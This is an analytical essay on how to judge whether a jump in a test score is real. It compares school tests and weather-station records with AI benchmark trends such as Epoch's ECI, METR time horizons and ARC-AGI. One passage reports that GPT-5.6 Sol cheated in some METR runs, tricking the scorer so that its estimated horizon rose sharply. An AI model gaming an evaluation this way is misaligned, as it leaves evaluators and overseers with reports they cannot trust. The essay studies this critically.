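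The gap between white and black pupils in fourth-grade reading also moved in opposite directions on the two tests. On NAEP, it was a full standard deviation in 1998, slightly wider than four years earlier. On TAAS, it was about half as wide and shrinking fast. Klein and colleagues consider whether a ceiling narrowed the TAAS gap, since some pupils got nearly every question right and had little room to improve. A ceiling would narrow the gap artificially by capping the highest scores. But it would also make the overall gains on TAAS look smaller, so it can't explain why they were so large.

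Klein and colleagues gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the pupils had taken TAAS. Pupils' TAAS mathematics scores correlated at 0.81 with their TAAS reading scores, but at only 0.46 with their scores on another mathematics test. Two tests of different subjects correlated more strongly than two tests of the same subject, apparently because the two TAAS tests shared a method, a pattern Campbell and Fiske had described. Averaging scores by school normally raises correlations because individual luck cancels out. When Klein and colleagues did this, the three outside tests correlated with one another at 0.71 to 0.88, but the correlation between TAAS mathematics and the other mathematics test fell to 0.02.

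The school averages might look like this if some schools drilled their pupils for TAAS much harder than others. But the 20 schools came from one part of the state, and Klein and colleagues decline to generalise from them. They also say they don't know why TAAS and NAEP diverged, though they favour the explanation that class time went to narrow preparation for TAAS. They mention cheating and holding back weak pupils as other possible distortions. The comparison showed which measure to distrust, but finding out what had gone wrong with it would have taken a separate study.

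Studies that asked different questions about Texas could also seem to contradict each other. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes how the research organisation RAND published the paper by Klein and colleagues two weeks before the 2000 presidential election, after another RAND team had celebrated Texas's gains on NAEP. The first team compared Texas with other states on NAEP after adjusting for pupils' backgrounds, while Klein and colleagues asked whether the state's own test accurately reflected its progress. Both findings can be true, because Texas could compare well with other states on NAEP even if its own test gave a misleading picture of its progress.

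### The second measure makes mistakes too

A disagreement with NAEP doesn't by itself show that a state test is wrong. In *Two Watches*, Reardon, Ho and Min (2026) compared two-year trends on state tests and on NAEP between 2009 and 2024. State scores rose about 0.05 standard deviations more every two years, so the problem that Klein and colleagues found has persisted in a milder form. Over four years the typical difference would be about 0.10, compared with 0.18 to 0.34 for fourth-grade reading in Texas, depending on the group.

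NAEP's two-year trends had a reliability of only 0.49, so about half of the variation in states' measured trends was noise. NAEP typically tests about 1,750 pupils per state, grade and subject, while states test nearly everyone. State tests are therefore more precise than NAEP, but they are biased and NAEP is not. With the noise removed, Reardon and colleagues estimate that the true correlation between state-test and NAEP trends is 0.47 since 2009 and 0.61 since 2015, or up to 0.9 if they assume more error in the state figures.

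They conclude that the best estimate of progress uses both state tests and NAEP. Once they have corrected a state trend for its usual bias and pulled it towards the average to allow for noise, it sometimes predicts the true NAEP trend better than NAEP's own measurement does. An inflated benchmark can be useful in the same way. Suppose a developer's self-reported scores usually run five points above an outsider's. A self-reported jump of 20 points is still informative, and may be more precise than the outsider's result if the outsider ran only 50 questions.

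### The NAEP reading scores of 1986

NAEP showed a lone break in 1986. Rothman (1988) reported in *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* that the reading scores of 9-year-olds and 17-year-olds had fallen so steeply in two years that officials delayed publication while they looked for a cause. Archie Lapointe, NAEP's executive director, argued that if the drop had been real, everyone would have noticed that the country had a reading problem.

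Three comparisons supported the officials' suspicion. Reading scores for 13-year-olds had not declined, and *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) reports a slight improvement. Scores in the other subjects looked normal, which made a general problem with the sample less likely. Test publishers and state assessment offices also told officials that their own reading tests had not shown a similar fall. This last comparison is the closest to convergent replication, since other people had built those tests.

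Finding the cause was much harder. Officials looked into the sampling, the statistics, the types of question and the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger on a day when pupils were taking the test, but none of these explained the result. The Education Department then appointed a panel of 15 experts. *NAEP’s ‘Anomaly’ Blamed on Changes In Test’s Design* (Rothman, 1988) describes two changes that the panel thought might have hurt weaker pupils. NAEP gave the test 22 days earlier in 1986 than in 1984, and asked pupils more questions about their background. The panel also noticed that the gap between strong and weak pupils had widened, which a comparison of averages had not revealed. It also suggested that the 1984 scores might have been too high, because stricter graduation rules could have driven weak students out of school before the test. A break can come from a fault in the earlier data,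 so the models just before a jump deserve as much scrutiny as the one that jumped.

One panellist, the Harvard reading researcher Jeanne Chall, thought the drop was real. Schools had been moving away from phonics, the teaching of reading through the sounds of letters, and she argued that this could have harmed weak 9-year-olds in particular. If she was right, the normal scores of 13-year-olds were no evidence against the drop. Edward Haertel, who chaired the panel, replied that curricula don't change fast enough to cause such a steep fall.

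NAEP settled most of the question with an experiment. In 1988 it gave pupils both the 1984 and 1986 versions of the test, so any difference between the versions had to come from the test and not from a change in how well the country's pupils could read. *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990) reported the results. According to *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990), the report concluded that the steep drop probably arose because the 1986 test had put the 1984 questions in a different context. The questions themselves had not changed, so a new version of a benchmark could also shift scores even if it contains the same problems.

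The report also concluded that reading had declined slightly at all three ages between 1984 and 1986 and recovered by 1988, and it described the results as "not fully understood". Officials again left the 1986 results out of the trend. With that year omitted, Education Week (1990) reported that 17-year-olds had improved between 1984 and 1988 while 9-year-olds had stayed level.

The report's best-known advice was "When measuring change, do not change the measure", but sometimes a measure has to change anyway. Haertel (2016), in *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments*, explains that when NAEP updated its long-running trend tests in 2003–04, it ran the old and new procedures side by side. The results differed by a few points, and NAEP could continue the trend on the same scale. A benchmark builder who changes the harness can do the same by running several models on both versions for a while.

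### What weather stations reveal about error rates

The school cases show that a lone break can expose a faulty measure, but two cases are too few to show how often the method goes wrong. Climate researchers have measured the error rate, because they have thousands of series to compare and can simulate more. A station's readings may jump because the weather changed or because somebody moved the thermometer, and researchers check neighbouring stations to decide which happened.

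*Homogenization of Temperature Series via Pairwise Comparisons* (Menne and Williams, 2009) describes an automatic method for finding sudden shifts in the temperature records of US stations. For each station, the program usually picks 40 well-correlated neighbours and subtracts their monthly temperatures from the station's own, which mostly cancels out weather that affects the whole area. It searches each series of differences for sudden shifts. If station A moves to a rooftop and starts to read one degree too high, the differences A−B, A−C and A−D all jump in the same month, while B−C, B−D and C−D stay flat. The program attributes the shift to A because A is the only station common to all the jumps. At Chula Vista in California, it found two shifts that matched recorded moves of the station in 1982 and 1985.

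Menne and Williams tested the program on 1,000 simulated groups of 21 stations, each with a century of monthly data and sudden shifts at random dates. It found about 67% of the shifts. Most of the shifts it missed were smaller than half a standard deviation of the monthly readings. Of the shifts it reported, 6.8% were false. When some stations also had gradual local drifts, the false share rose to about 20%, partly because the program mistook the start or end of a drift for a sudden shift.

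Another set of simulations compared this pairwise method with the more common practice of checking the station against the average of its neighbours. In one scenario the station had no shifts, but each of its five neighbours had two. The pairwise method correctly found no shift at the station 95.2% of the time, while the averaging method always attributed the neighbours' shifts to the station. However, the pairwise method needs at least seven neighbours to detect real shifts as well as averaging does.

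Comparing a single benchmark with an index such as the ECI means comparing it with an average of related benchmarks. If leaked answers inflate several coding benchmarks in the index, a sound mathematics benchmark may appear to fall behind, and the analyst may look for a fault that isn't there. Comparing benchmarks in pairs avoids this, but few abilities have seven good benchmarks with long records. With three or four, the analyst should expect to miss many real faults.

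Comparing stations can't reveal a change that affects all of them at once. In the mid and late 1980s, about two-thirds of the stations in one large US network switched from liquid thermometers to electronic ones. The switch was detectable because stations made it at different times. Menne and Williams note that the comparison would not work if all the stations had made such a change on the same date. Similarly, comparing testers' scores can reveal the effect of a new harness if they adopt it in different months, but not if they all adopt it on the day a model comes out.

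Williams, Menne and Thorne (2012) tested how spread out in time the station changes must be for the method to work, in *Benchmarking the performance of pairwise homogenization of surface temperatures in the United States*. Thorne built eight artificial sets of US temperature records, planted errors in seven, and withheld the details from the other two until they had run the program. In the hardest of the realistic cases, 70% of stations changed within seven years, mostly in the same direction, and the errors added false warming to the national trend. With its standard settings, the program removed more than 95% of the error. All 100 versions with randomly varied settings also moved the trend closer to the truth. Where error remained, the program had nearly always corrected too little, because neighbouring stations with the same fault hide part of it.

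The program did worse in a case with many small errors, mostly in the same direction, and removed only part of the bias. AI benchmarks probably resemble this case more than the others. Changes such as a slightly better prompt or a slightly larger token budget would each have too small an effect to detect, but together they could raise a trend.

Menne and Williams also admit that their method removes some real changes. The air at a station may warm because a city has grown around it. Researchers who want to measure the climate of the region accept losing that real warming when they adjust the station to match its neighbours. An analyst of AI scores who dismisses every lone break will likewise discard any ability that only one benchmark tests.

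### Lone breaks in AI scores

An early example in AI was a fall in scores. In July 2023 the computer scientists Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, on 500 questions about whether a number was prime. Its accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and many users took this as proof that the model had become worse. Over the same months the accuracy of GPT-3.5, an older model, rose from 7.4% to 86.8%.

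All 500 numbers in the test were prime. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, of Princeton University, tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. They found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite", whatever the number. A model that says "prime" 98% of the time without checking scores 98% on primes and 2% on composites, or 50% on an even mixture. A model that says "composite" 98% of the time also scores 50% on that mixture. On this reading, GPT-4 had switched from guessing "prime" to guessing "composite", and GPT-3.5 had switched the other way.

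Chen and colleagues later published results on an even mixture of primes and composites, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%. They attributed the fall partly to the June version not working step by step when asked. The two checks differ on how accurate the March version was, but a fall to 51% is much smaller than a fall to 2.4%, and neither check supports the idea that GPT-4 had lost a reliable ability to identify primes. The same mistake is still easy to make with any benchmark on which one answer is always right, such as a safety test on which the model should refuse every request.

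A lone jump can also come from confusion about which model earned the score. LMArena is a website that ranks models by showing people two anonymous answers to their question and asking which they prefer. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a score that put the model second on the site, but that score came from an experimental version Meta had tuned for conversation. The version people could download ranked around 32nd when LMArena later tested it.

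The voters did prefer the experimental version's answers. The error was applying that result to a different model. An analyst can catch this by asking which exact version produced each score, and by treating a missing version name as a reason for doubt.

METR had a different problem in June 2026 because GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in some runs. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored those runs. The lowest estimate must come from counting them as failures and the highest from counting them as successes.

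The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. If the time horizon doubles every four months, the choice of scoring rule changes the estimate by as much as about a year and a half of progress would. The longest tasks in METR's original suite took people about 30 hours, so the two higher figures also depend on extending a fitted curve well beyond tasks of that length. METR did not consider the results robust.

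Sol may well have been better than earlier models, but an analyst would have reported an enormous jump from the highest figure alone and an ordinary result from the lowest alone. Other benchmarks could help only if they handled cheating differently, because a second suite that also rewarded tricking the scorer would show a jump that came from cheating rather than ability.

### A jump that the next benchmark was too hard to show

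In the cases so far, analysts who doubted a break that appeared on only one measure were at least partly right. OpenAI's o3 shows why that doubt should not be automatic. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. GPT-4o scored about 5% on these puzzles in 2024, and OpenAI's later o1 model scored about 30%. In December 2024 an early version of o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing power.

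ARC Prize, which runs the test, released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. That May it reported that o3 scored 3.0% on the new puzzles. Anyone who always dismissed a jump that showed up on only one measure would have concluded that the December jump was an artefact of the first benchmark. There was some reason to think so, because OpenAI had trained the December version of o3 on most of ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles. The model might have learned the style of those puzzles without becoming much better at unfamiliar ones.

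But ARC-AGI-2 could hardly have shown a gain, because no AI model was then scoring more than a few per cent on it. If it has the same slope on the ECI scale as ARC-AGI-1, 0.21, a model ten index points less capable than o3 would score about 0.4%. On 120 puzzles, o3 would solve about four and the weaker model one or none. The same ten-point gain would raise a score on ARC-AGI-1 from 25% to over 70%. The low score on ARC-AGI-2 showed that o3 could not do such puzzles as well as people, but it was almost no evidence about whether o3 had improved on o1.

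The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was also a different model from the one ARC Prize had tested in December 2024, and it ran with less computing power. At its medium setting it scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1, down from the earlier model's 87.5%. The drop therefore reflects the change of model and settings. That score was still well above o1's, so ARC-AGI-1 alone shows that part of the jump survived in the released product.

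By February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2. This shows that AI models could solve the puzzles and that the flat scores of May 2025 were a floor effect. It doesn't show that the early o3 had the ability, because the later score came from a newer model by another company, and developers had almost a year to study the new puzzles before then.

The speed of the climb also leaves room for doubt. With the same assumed slope, going from 3.0% to 84.6% takes about 25 index points. At the recent pace of 15 points a year, we would expect only about 12 in the ten months after o3's release. ARC-AGI-2 may have a steeper slope than its predecessor, or the expensive settings of Deep Think may account for some of the difference. Developers may also have made faster progress on this kind of puzzle than on other things. The December jump could therefore have been the start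 of a broad improvement in reasoning that showed up on ARC-AGI-2 only later, or o3 could have been good at one family of puzzles and later models at the next.

The accounts lead to different predictions about tests that are neither at a floor nor related to ARC. OpenAI's announcement also reported a jump on one such test, the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, from 2% for earlier models to about 25%. The released o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it a few months later. Part of the difference may again come from the change of model and settings. Because 10% is still a large advance on 2%, the result favours the first account, though less strongly than the announced score did.

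### From a pattern to the next check

Most benchmarks have faults, so anyone who investigates a lone break will usually find something wrong with the benchmark. AI researchers could guard against this by copying a precaution that Reardon and colleagues took when looking for states that had changed their tests without clearly saying so. They picked out cases where state and NAEP trends differed by more than 0.15 standard deviations and mixed in placebo cases where the trends differed by less than 0.05. They then searched the records of every case without knowing which kind it was. They found a few real changes, all in cases where the trends differed by more than 0.15.

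If the placebos had shown as many changes, the changes would not have explained the differences. Similarly, an auditor who doesn't know the scores could examine the benchmark that jumped alongside two that didn't. If all three have a similar number of bad questions, the bad questions probably didn't cause the jump.

The most useful check depends on which measures show the break. The explanations in the table are starting points, and more than one can be true.

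| Pattern of results | Likely explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| A break on one measure only | Leaked questions, training for that test, or a change in procedure or scoring; a real gain if the other measures are near a floor or ceiling | Work out whether the others could have moved, then run an older model under the new procedure and both models on fresh questions |
| Breaks in one format only, such as tests with LLM judges | A model that suits the format better, for example by writing longer answers | Put the same questions in another format, or have people mark a sample |
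| Breaks in one domain only | A real but narrow gain, perhaps from targeted training | Test tasks in that domain that developers had little reason to practise, and name the gain accordingly |
| Breaks in one developer's reports only | Favourable settings, a special version of the model, or selective publication | Have an outsider run the released version and its predecessor in the same set-up |
| Breaks in opposite directions | Tests that reward opposite habits, or that measure different abilities | Read the answers, and add questions on which the habitual answer is wrong |

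## Did AI progress speed up in 2024?

The case that frontier models in general began to improve faster in 2024 starts from two measures that seem to agree. Epoch AI reports that the best score on the ECI rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. It also estimates that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024.

### Six months between the dates

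Epoch's 17-month interval for when the ECI bends implies a standard error of about five months. If METR's date is equally uncertain, the gap between the two dates has a standard error of about seven months, and two analyses of the same real break would give dates within a year of each other nine times in ten. The April and October dates could therefore mark the same break.

But if nothing had changed and each search placed a false bend at random within a two-year stretch of data, the two dates would still fall within a year of each other 75% of the time, and within six months 44% of the time. Two estimates of one real break would fall within six months of each other about 59% of the time. That is only about 1.3 times as often, so nearly all the evidence for a real break has to come from both lines bending upwards.

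METR's date is uncertain. One analyst refitted the series many times, leaving out a random fifth of the models each time, and got a typical date of late April 2024, almost the same as the ECI's.

The date of any speed-up is hard to determine because the record score barely moved at first and then rose quickly. In the table that Epoch AI published in September 2026, GPT-4 scores 126.2 in March 2023, and almost a year later the record, held by Claude 3 Opus, is 126.5. The record reaches 130.0 by June 2024 and 136.6 in September with o1-mini, one of OpenAI's first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR's series has the same flat stretch, with a horizon of 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4 and 3.6 minutes for the November 2023 version (METR 2026).

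Epoch's two fitted lines have to meet, so they can't represent a stall followed by a jump. The steeper line has to start early enough to reach the higher scores. A line that rises 15 points a year and passes through o1-mini's score would have been at 127.6, GPT-4 Turbo's score, in February 2024. So a fitted bend in April is compatible with a jump in September.

### Eight curves on four metrics

Ho and colleagues found the first evidence for the bend, but the 1.95-fold speed-up they measured fell just short of the threshold of 2 they had set. They also found that a straight line fitted to the scores up to September 2024 would have only slightly underestimated the following year's scores.

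Epoch AI's study of 16 April 2026 was a harder test, because it compared curves by how well they forecast later scores. It covered four metrics:

- the ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022;
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, in the newer version of the task suite;
- a mathematics index, which combines results on MATH Level 5, FrontierMath, the practice competition OTIS Mock AIME and the MathArena collection;
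- an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code and get five attempts and no outside tools.

One of the eight candidate curves was a single straight line, which means steady progress. Another was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with a jump allowed between them. A third was a piecewise line that could bend once if the bend improved the BIC. The other five could speed up smoothly: a line whose slope grows with the logarithm of time, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential, and a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a finite date.

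To compare the curves, the researchers used *expanding-window cross-validation*. They fitted each curve to the earliest models only, predicted the scores of the later ones, then added one more model and repeated. The first window ended in January 2024 for METR's data, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. Their main measure, chosen in advance, was the error on models up to six months ahead. A curve that bends to follow noise does badly on this test, even though it fits the earlier data very well.

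They also tested how stable the ranking was by rerunning it without one model at a time, or without a tenth of the days, and kept every curve that beat the winner in at least 5% of the reruns. They repeated the whole analysis on four versions of the data and reached the same broad conclusions each time.

On the ECI, METR's horizons and the mathematics index, progress since 2023 was faster than a single straight line would predict. Across these three metrics, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models fit best. The line for reasoning models started higher and was roughly two to three times as steep. Several smoothly accelerating curves also fit well, so the exact current rate of progress is uncertain. On WeirdML, a single straight line fit best.

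Epoch warns that the three accelerating metrics mostly cover programming and mathematics. AI companies have targeted both, and a program can check the answers. This makes them convenient for reinforcement learning, where a model gets a reward for each success. Progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up as much.

The gap between the two lines is less certain than it looks because it depends heavily on GPT-4. In its September update, Epoch AI estimates gains of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. The 6 is based on ten record-setting models, the first of which, GPT-4, came out almost a year before the second. A straight line fitted to those ten scores rises 6.4 points a year, or 10.7 without GPT-4.

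Models without long reasoning also improved quickly in 2024, from 126.5 in February to 137.6 for GPT-4.5 a year later. Either they sped up too, or GPT-4 was about a year ahead of other models, which spent 2023 catching up. In the second case, the "before" period looks slow partly because GPT-4 was unusually good, and much of the apparent speed-up comes from measuring other models against it.

The evidence for the jump is stronger, because it doesn't depend on an estimate of how fast models improved before 2024. OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash came out within a week of each other in December 2024, and o1 scored 7.5 points higher, about half a year of progress at the recent pace. The gap could still come from an index that gives reasoning too much weight. It also doesn't show which change was responsible, since Epoch notes that companies began to use more computing power per answer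 and more reinforcement learning at about the same time.

### What the metrics have in common

Three accelerating metrics would be impressive if their errors were independent. The table sets out the main overlaps.

| | ECI | Mathematics index | METR's time horizon | WeirdML index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 41 benchmarks in several subjects | Four sources of mathematics problems | 228 tasks, mostly software | One benchmark |
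| Overlap with the ECI | – | At least FrontierMath and OTIS Mock AIME | No known shared tasks | WeirdML is one of the ECI's benchmarks |
| Source of difficulty | Models' scores | Models' answers | Time that people need | Models' scores |
| Statistical curve | Logistic, one slope per benchmark | Logistic, one slope per question | Logistic, one slope per model | Logistic, one slope per question |
| Result | Faster | Faster | Faster | Steady |

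The ECI and the mathematics index share problems, models and much of the testing, so a bend in both is little more than one piece of evidence. Their later slopes are also similar partly because Epoch rescaled the mathematics index to the ECI's two fixed points, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Both indices therefore rise by exactly 20 points between June 2024 and August 2025, and the comparison depends on the models released before and after that period.

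METR's horizon is much more independent, since METR tests the models itself on its own tasks. It also can't be an input to the ECI, because Epoch AI accepts only benchmarks scored between 0 and 1. But all four metrics use an S-shaped logistic curve and depend on the same small group of frontier models, so anything unusual about GPT-4 affects every trend line. Their agreement therefore counts as evidence from about two independent measures rather than three.

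### Could one artefact have bent both lines?

Some critics argue that a change in the benchmarks could explain the apparent speed-up. From 2024 onwards, researchers published many new benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, just as companies began to train reasoning models. If the newer benchmarks depend more on reasoning, the ECI gradually comes to measure a different mix of abilities.

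An invented example shows how this could create a bend. Suppose models' knowledge grows by a steady 5 points a year and their reasoning by a steady 15. Old benchmarks depend 90% on knowledge and 10% on reasoning, so scores on them rise by 6 points a year. New benchmarks reverse the proportions, so scores on them rise by 14. An index that moves from the old benchmarks to the new ones will bend from 6 points a year to 14, even though neither ability sped up.

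The critics' evidence is that benchmarks from 2024 onwards have about 1.5 times the discrimination of older ones in the index, or about twice without a statistical penalty that compresses these values. The pattern is similar in the mathematics index, where the only benchmark from before 2024, MATH Level 5, has 30% to 40% lower discrimination than the others.

Steeper slopes alone don't bend the index, because the formula allows for them. An error arises only if the new benchmarks also measure a different ability, or if the logistic curve fits old benchmarks worse than new ones. We would expect steeper slopes in either case, but also if builders had chosen questions of more similar difficulty. The steeper slopes are therefore a reason to investigate the ECI's bend, but they fall well short of explaining it.

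Epoch AI claims that a change in the index's slope indicates faster or slower progress. That holds only if the benchmarks keep measuring the same thing, which the critics doubt.

### The joint in METR's suite

METR's suite combines different sets of tasks, though they aren't old and new benchmarks in the same sense. According to METR (2026), it contains 66 very short software tasks (SWAA), 157 mostly longer tasks (HCAST), and 5 research-engineering tasks. The critics point out that SWAA is roughly the easiest quarter of the suite, and that models' overall pass rate starts to climb faster once it reaches about 25%.

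The critics expect longer tasks to separate models more sharply because they have more steps. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes ten steps in a row 35% of the time. At 95% a step, it completes them 60% of the time, so a 5-point gain on each step becomes a 25-point gain on the whole task. If models crossed from SWAA to HCAST in 2024, the critics argue, METR's line would have bent then even if models improved steadily.

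This argument has a gap. A steeper curve means that success rates change faster around the 50% point, but it doesn't necessarily move that point, which is the horizon. The switch from SWAA to HCAST tasks would make the horizon grow faster only if each doubling of task length added less difficulty for models in HCAST than in SWAA. Suppose each doubling adds two units of difficulty in SWAA and one in HCAST, and models gain four units of ability a year. Their horizon would then double every six months in the SWAA range and every three months in the HCAST range.

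That could be what happened. *How to game the METR plot*, an essay that criticises the measure, argues that the claimed relation between task length and success looks good only for the SWAA tasks, which take from one second to one minute, and that longer tasks behave differently. The essay also reproduces METR's trend using only each model's overall pass rate, not which tasks it passed, and assuming the same slope for every model. So the trend depends heavily on how the suite spreads its tasks over different lengths. In METR's first version, a fit to HCAST alone also gave a steeper trend than the full suite.

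The dates match less well than the pass rates. If the joint is near one minute, GPT-4 had already passed it in March 2023, with a horizon of 3.5 minutes, at least a year before the bend. The transition is gradual, so this doesn't rule out the joint.

METR's own checks don't support a large effect either. Removing the SWAA tasks changed METR's results by less than 10%. A 10% change in the horizon is about a seventh of a doubling, and the horizon doubled about six and a half times between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. But this check mattered most for recent models, and the objection is mainly about older ones.

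The critics also point out that, in the same analysis, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 when METR changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The horizon fell even though the model's results were now strictly better, because failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve and moved its 50% point towards longer tasks. The critics think the fit forces two sets of tasks with different slopes into one curve. But the change made a substantial difference only for Opus 4.6, which is close to the upper end of the suite, so it is weak evidence about a bend in 2024.

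METR lists two more direct checks that it did not have room for. One fits a curve with a separate slope for each task, and the other lets a task's difficulty for models differ from the time people need. Those fits would address the critics' objections better than any argument about the breakpoint in the trend.

### METR's changing doubling times

The suite itself changed in January 2026. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which took the total from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It then re-estimated 14 of its 33 models. The estimated doubling times changed as follows:

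| Period | First version | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole series since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, using old estimates for three early models |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Older models now looked weaker and newer ones stronger. The horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and it found that changing the testing software had little effect. Changing the tasks alone made progress since 2023 look about 20% faster, half of the 40% acceleration that Epoch found on the same measure.

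This supports the critics' general case, since the mix of tasks clearly affects the measured growth rate. But on both versions, horizons have grown about 1.5 times as fast since 2024 as since 2023. On the old suite, the doubling time is 165 days measured from 2023 and 109 days measured from 2024. On the new suite, it is 131 and 89 days. The periods overlap, so 1.5 understates the contrast between 2023 and the later years.

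The ECI is consistent with METR on the size of the change. When Epoch AI launched the index, it noted that 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the horizon. At 8 points a year, the horizon would double every seven and a half months, and at 15 points, every four months. METR's original long-run figure was about seven months, and its figures since 2024 are between three and four. Any artefact would have to distort two quite different scales by similar amounts, which is possible but gives critics more to explain.

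METR corrected a mistake in March 2026 that had also exaggerated the trend. Its fit had penalised steep curves, which tended to shorten weak models' horizons and lengthen strong models'. METR says the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, which is about a third of a doubling, too little to remove the bend. Correcting for errors in the estimated task lengths could cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, but METR found no substantial effect on any model before Opus 4.5. In a January note for METR (2026), one of the measure's main authors wrote that many people overstate its precision.

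### Why WeirdML stayed on its line

WeirdML is the only one of Epoch's four metrics that didn't bend, and each explanation of the 2024 data has to account for it.

Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML might not have benefited if companies trained reasoning models on mathematics and conventional coding, since few companies have trained models to work with five attempts and no tools. In that case, WeirdML would be a control measure, and it stayed on trend as expected. But WeirdML is also a programming benchmark. If the speed-up disappears when a coding task comes in an unfamiliar format, the gain is narrower than "programming" and may consist largely of using tools and many attempts well.

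The shared-artefact explanation also predicts a flat line on WeirdML, because the benchmark has a single set of tasks, with no old and new parts to join, and its discrimination is low. This supports the critics, although they already knew the result when they made the argument.

Alternatively, a real change may not show up on WeirdML because its record covers only about a year before reasoning models appeared. A rough calculation assumes five record-setting models spread over that year, ten over the next 18 months, and a rise in the true pace from 8 to 15 points a year. If the scores scatter around their trend by 3 points, a standard test would detect the change about 37% of the time, even with its date known. If they scatter by 1.5 points, the test would detect it about 90% of the time.

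The probability of a broad speed-up depends on that scatter. The estimate here starts from even odds and assumes that the ECI and METR's horizon would each detect a real speed-up 80% of the time and show a false break 38% of the time, the rate Ho and colleagues found in simulations. It also allows a 20% chance that one artefact would bend both trends without a real change. The agreement between the two measures then has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of a speed-up. If WeirdML has the larger scatter, its straight trend lowers the ratio to 1.3, and the probability of a broad speed-up is 57%. If it has the smaller scatter, the probability is 18%.

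These inputs are guesses, and the 38% may be too pessimistic for a bend that survived Epoch's forecasting test. But the calculation concerns only a speed-up broad enough to reach WeirdML. A narrower speed-up, in the mathematics and coding that companies trained for, currently fits the evidence best. It explains the jump at o1, the bends on the two mostly separate measures and the straight line on WeirdML, and it doesn't require a coincidence between the ECI's changing benchmarks and METR's joint. It is still unclear how much of the bend remains after allowing for GPT-4's early lead.

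### What would settle it

The most useful experiment would give old and new models the same set of tasks, with the same harness and token budget, so that a change in benchmarks or procedure couldn't be mistaken for a change in the rate of progress. The tasks would need to cover a wide range of difficulty, because a set on which GPT-4 scores 30% may be too easy for current models. They would also need to be spread evenly across that range, unlike the tasks in METR's suite. Writing new questions in the style of old benchmarks would prevent leaks into training data.

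Other tests could separate the explanations further:

| Test | Faster only where companies trained | Shared artefact | Faster in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed mathematics and coding tasks | Bend | No bend | Bend |
| METR's data, with difficulty fitted separately for SWAA and HCAST | Bend | No bend | Bend |
| Fixed tasks in other subjects, graded by people | No bend | No bend | Bend |
| WeirdML with more models from 2022 and 2023 | No bend | No bend | Bend |

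The second test is the easiest, because METR has published its data and nobody would have to rerun a model. The fourth is also fairly easy, because anyone can still download 2023 models such as Llama 2 and Falcon-180B and test them to lengthen WeirdML's early record. But those models scored more than 12 points below GPT-4 on the ECI, so they would show how ordinary models improved in 2023, not how the frontier did.

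The frontier models of 2024 are hard to retest. METR left 19 models out of its re-estimate partly because companies had withdrawn some of them, and it could include the first GPT-4 and o1-preview only because it had run the new tasks on them before they were withdrawn. The newest models pose a different problem, since METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A fixed set would therefore need harder tasks for the newest models and saved answers from withdrawn ones. Testers can grade saved answers by a new standard, but they can't get a withdrawn model's answers to new questions.

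## Did Claude models pull ahead of their trend in 2026?

In 2026 Anthropic's models twice seemed to pull ahead of their trend, both times on the AECI, the company's own version of Epoch's index. In April one model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored well above the trend. In November METR concluded that the trend had been steeper since October 2025. Nobody outside Anthropic can recompute the AECI, so both claims need support from measures built by others.

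### One model above the line

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to a limited set of partners, largely because of its cybersecurity skills. To check whether the model was off trend, the company fitted two lines to the AECI scores of its record-setting models and divided the later slope by the earlier one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports a ratio between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of the three preceding models is used as the point where the slope changes. Growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year if that point is Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and from 15.7 to 67.4 if it is Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

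Much of that spread comes from the choice of when the second line starts, because the same score gives a higher ratio when the start is later. Suppose the old line rises 13.6 points a year and the new model scores 5.8 points above it. If the second line leaves the old one two months before that score, it has to climb 8.1 points in two months, which is 3.6 times the old rate. If it leaves four and a half months before, it has to climb 10.9 points, and the ratio is about 2.1.

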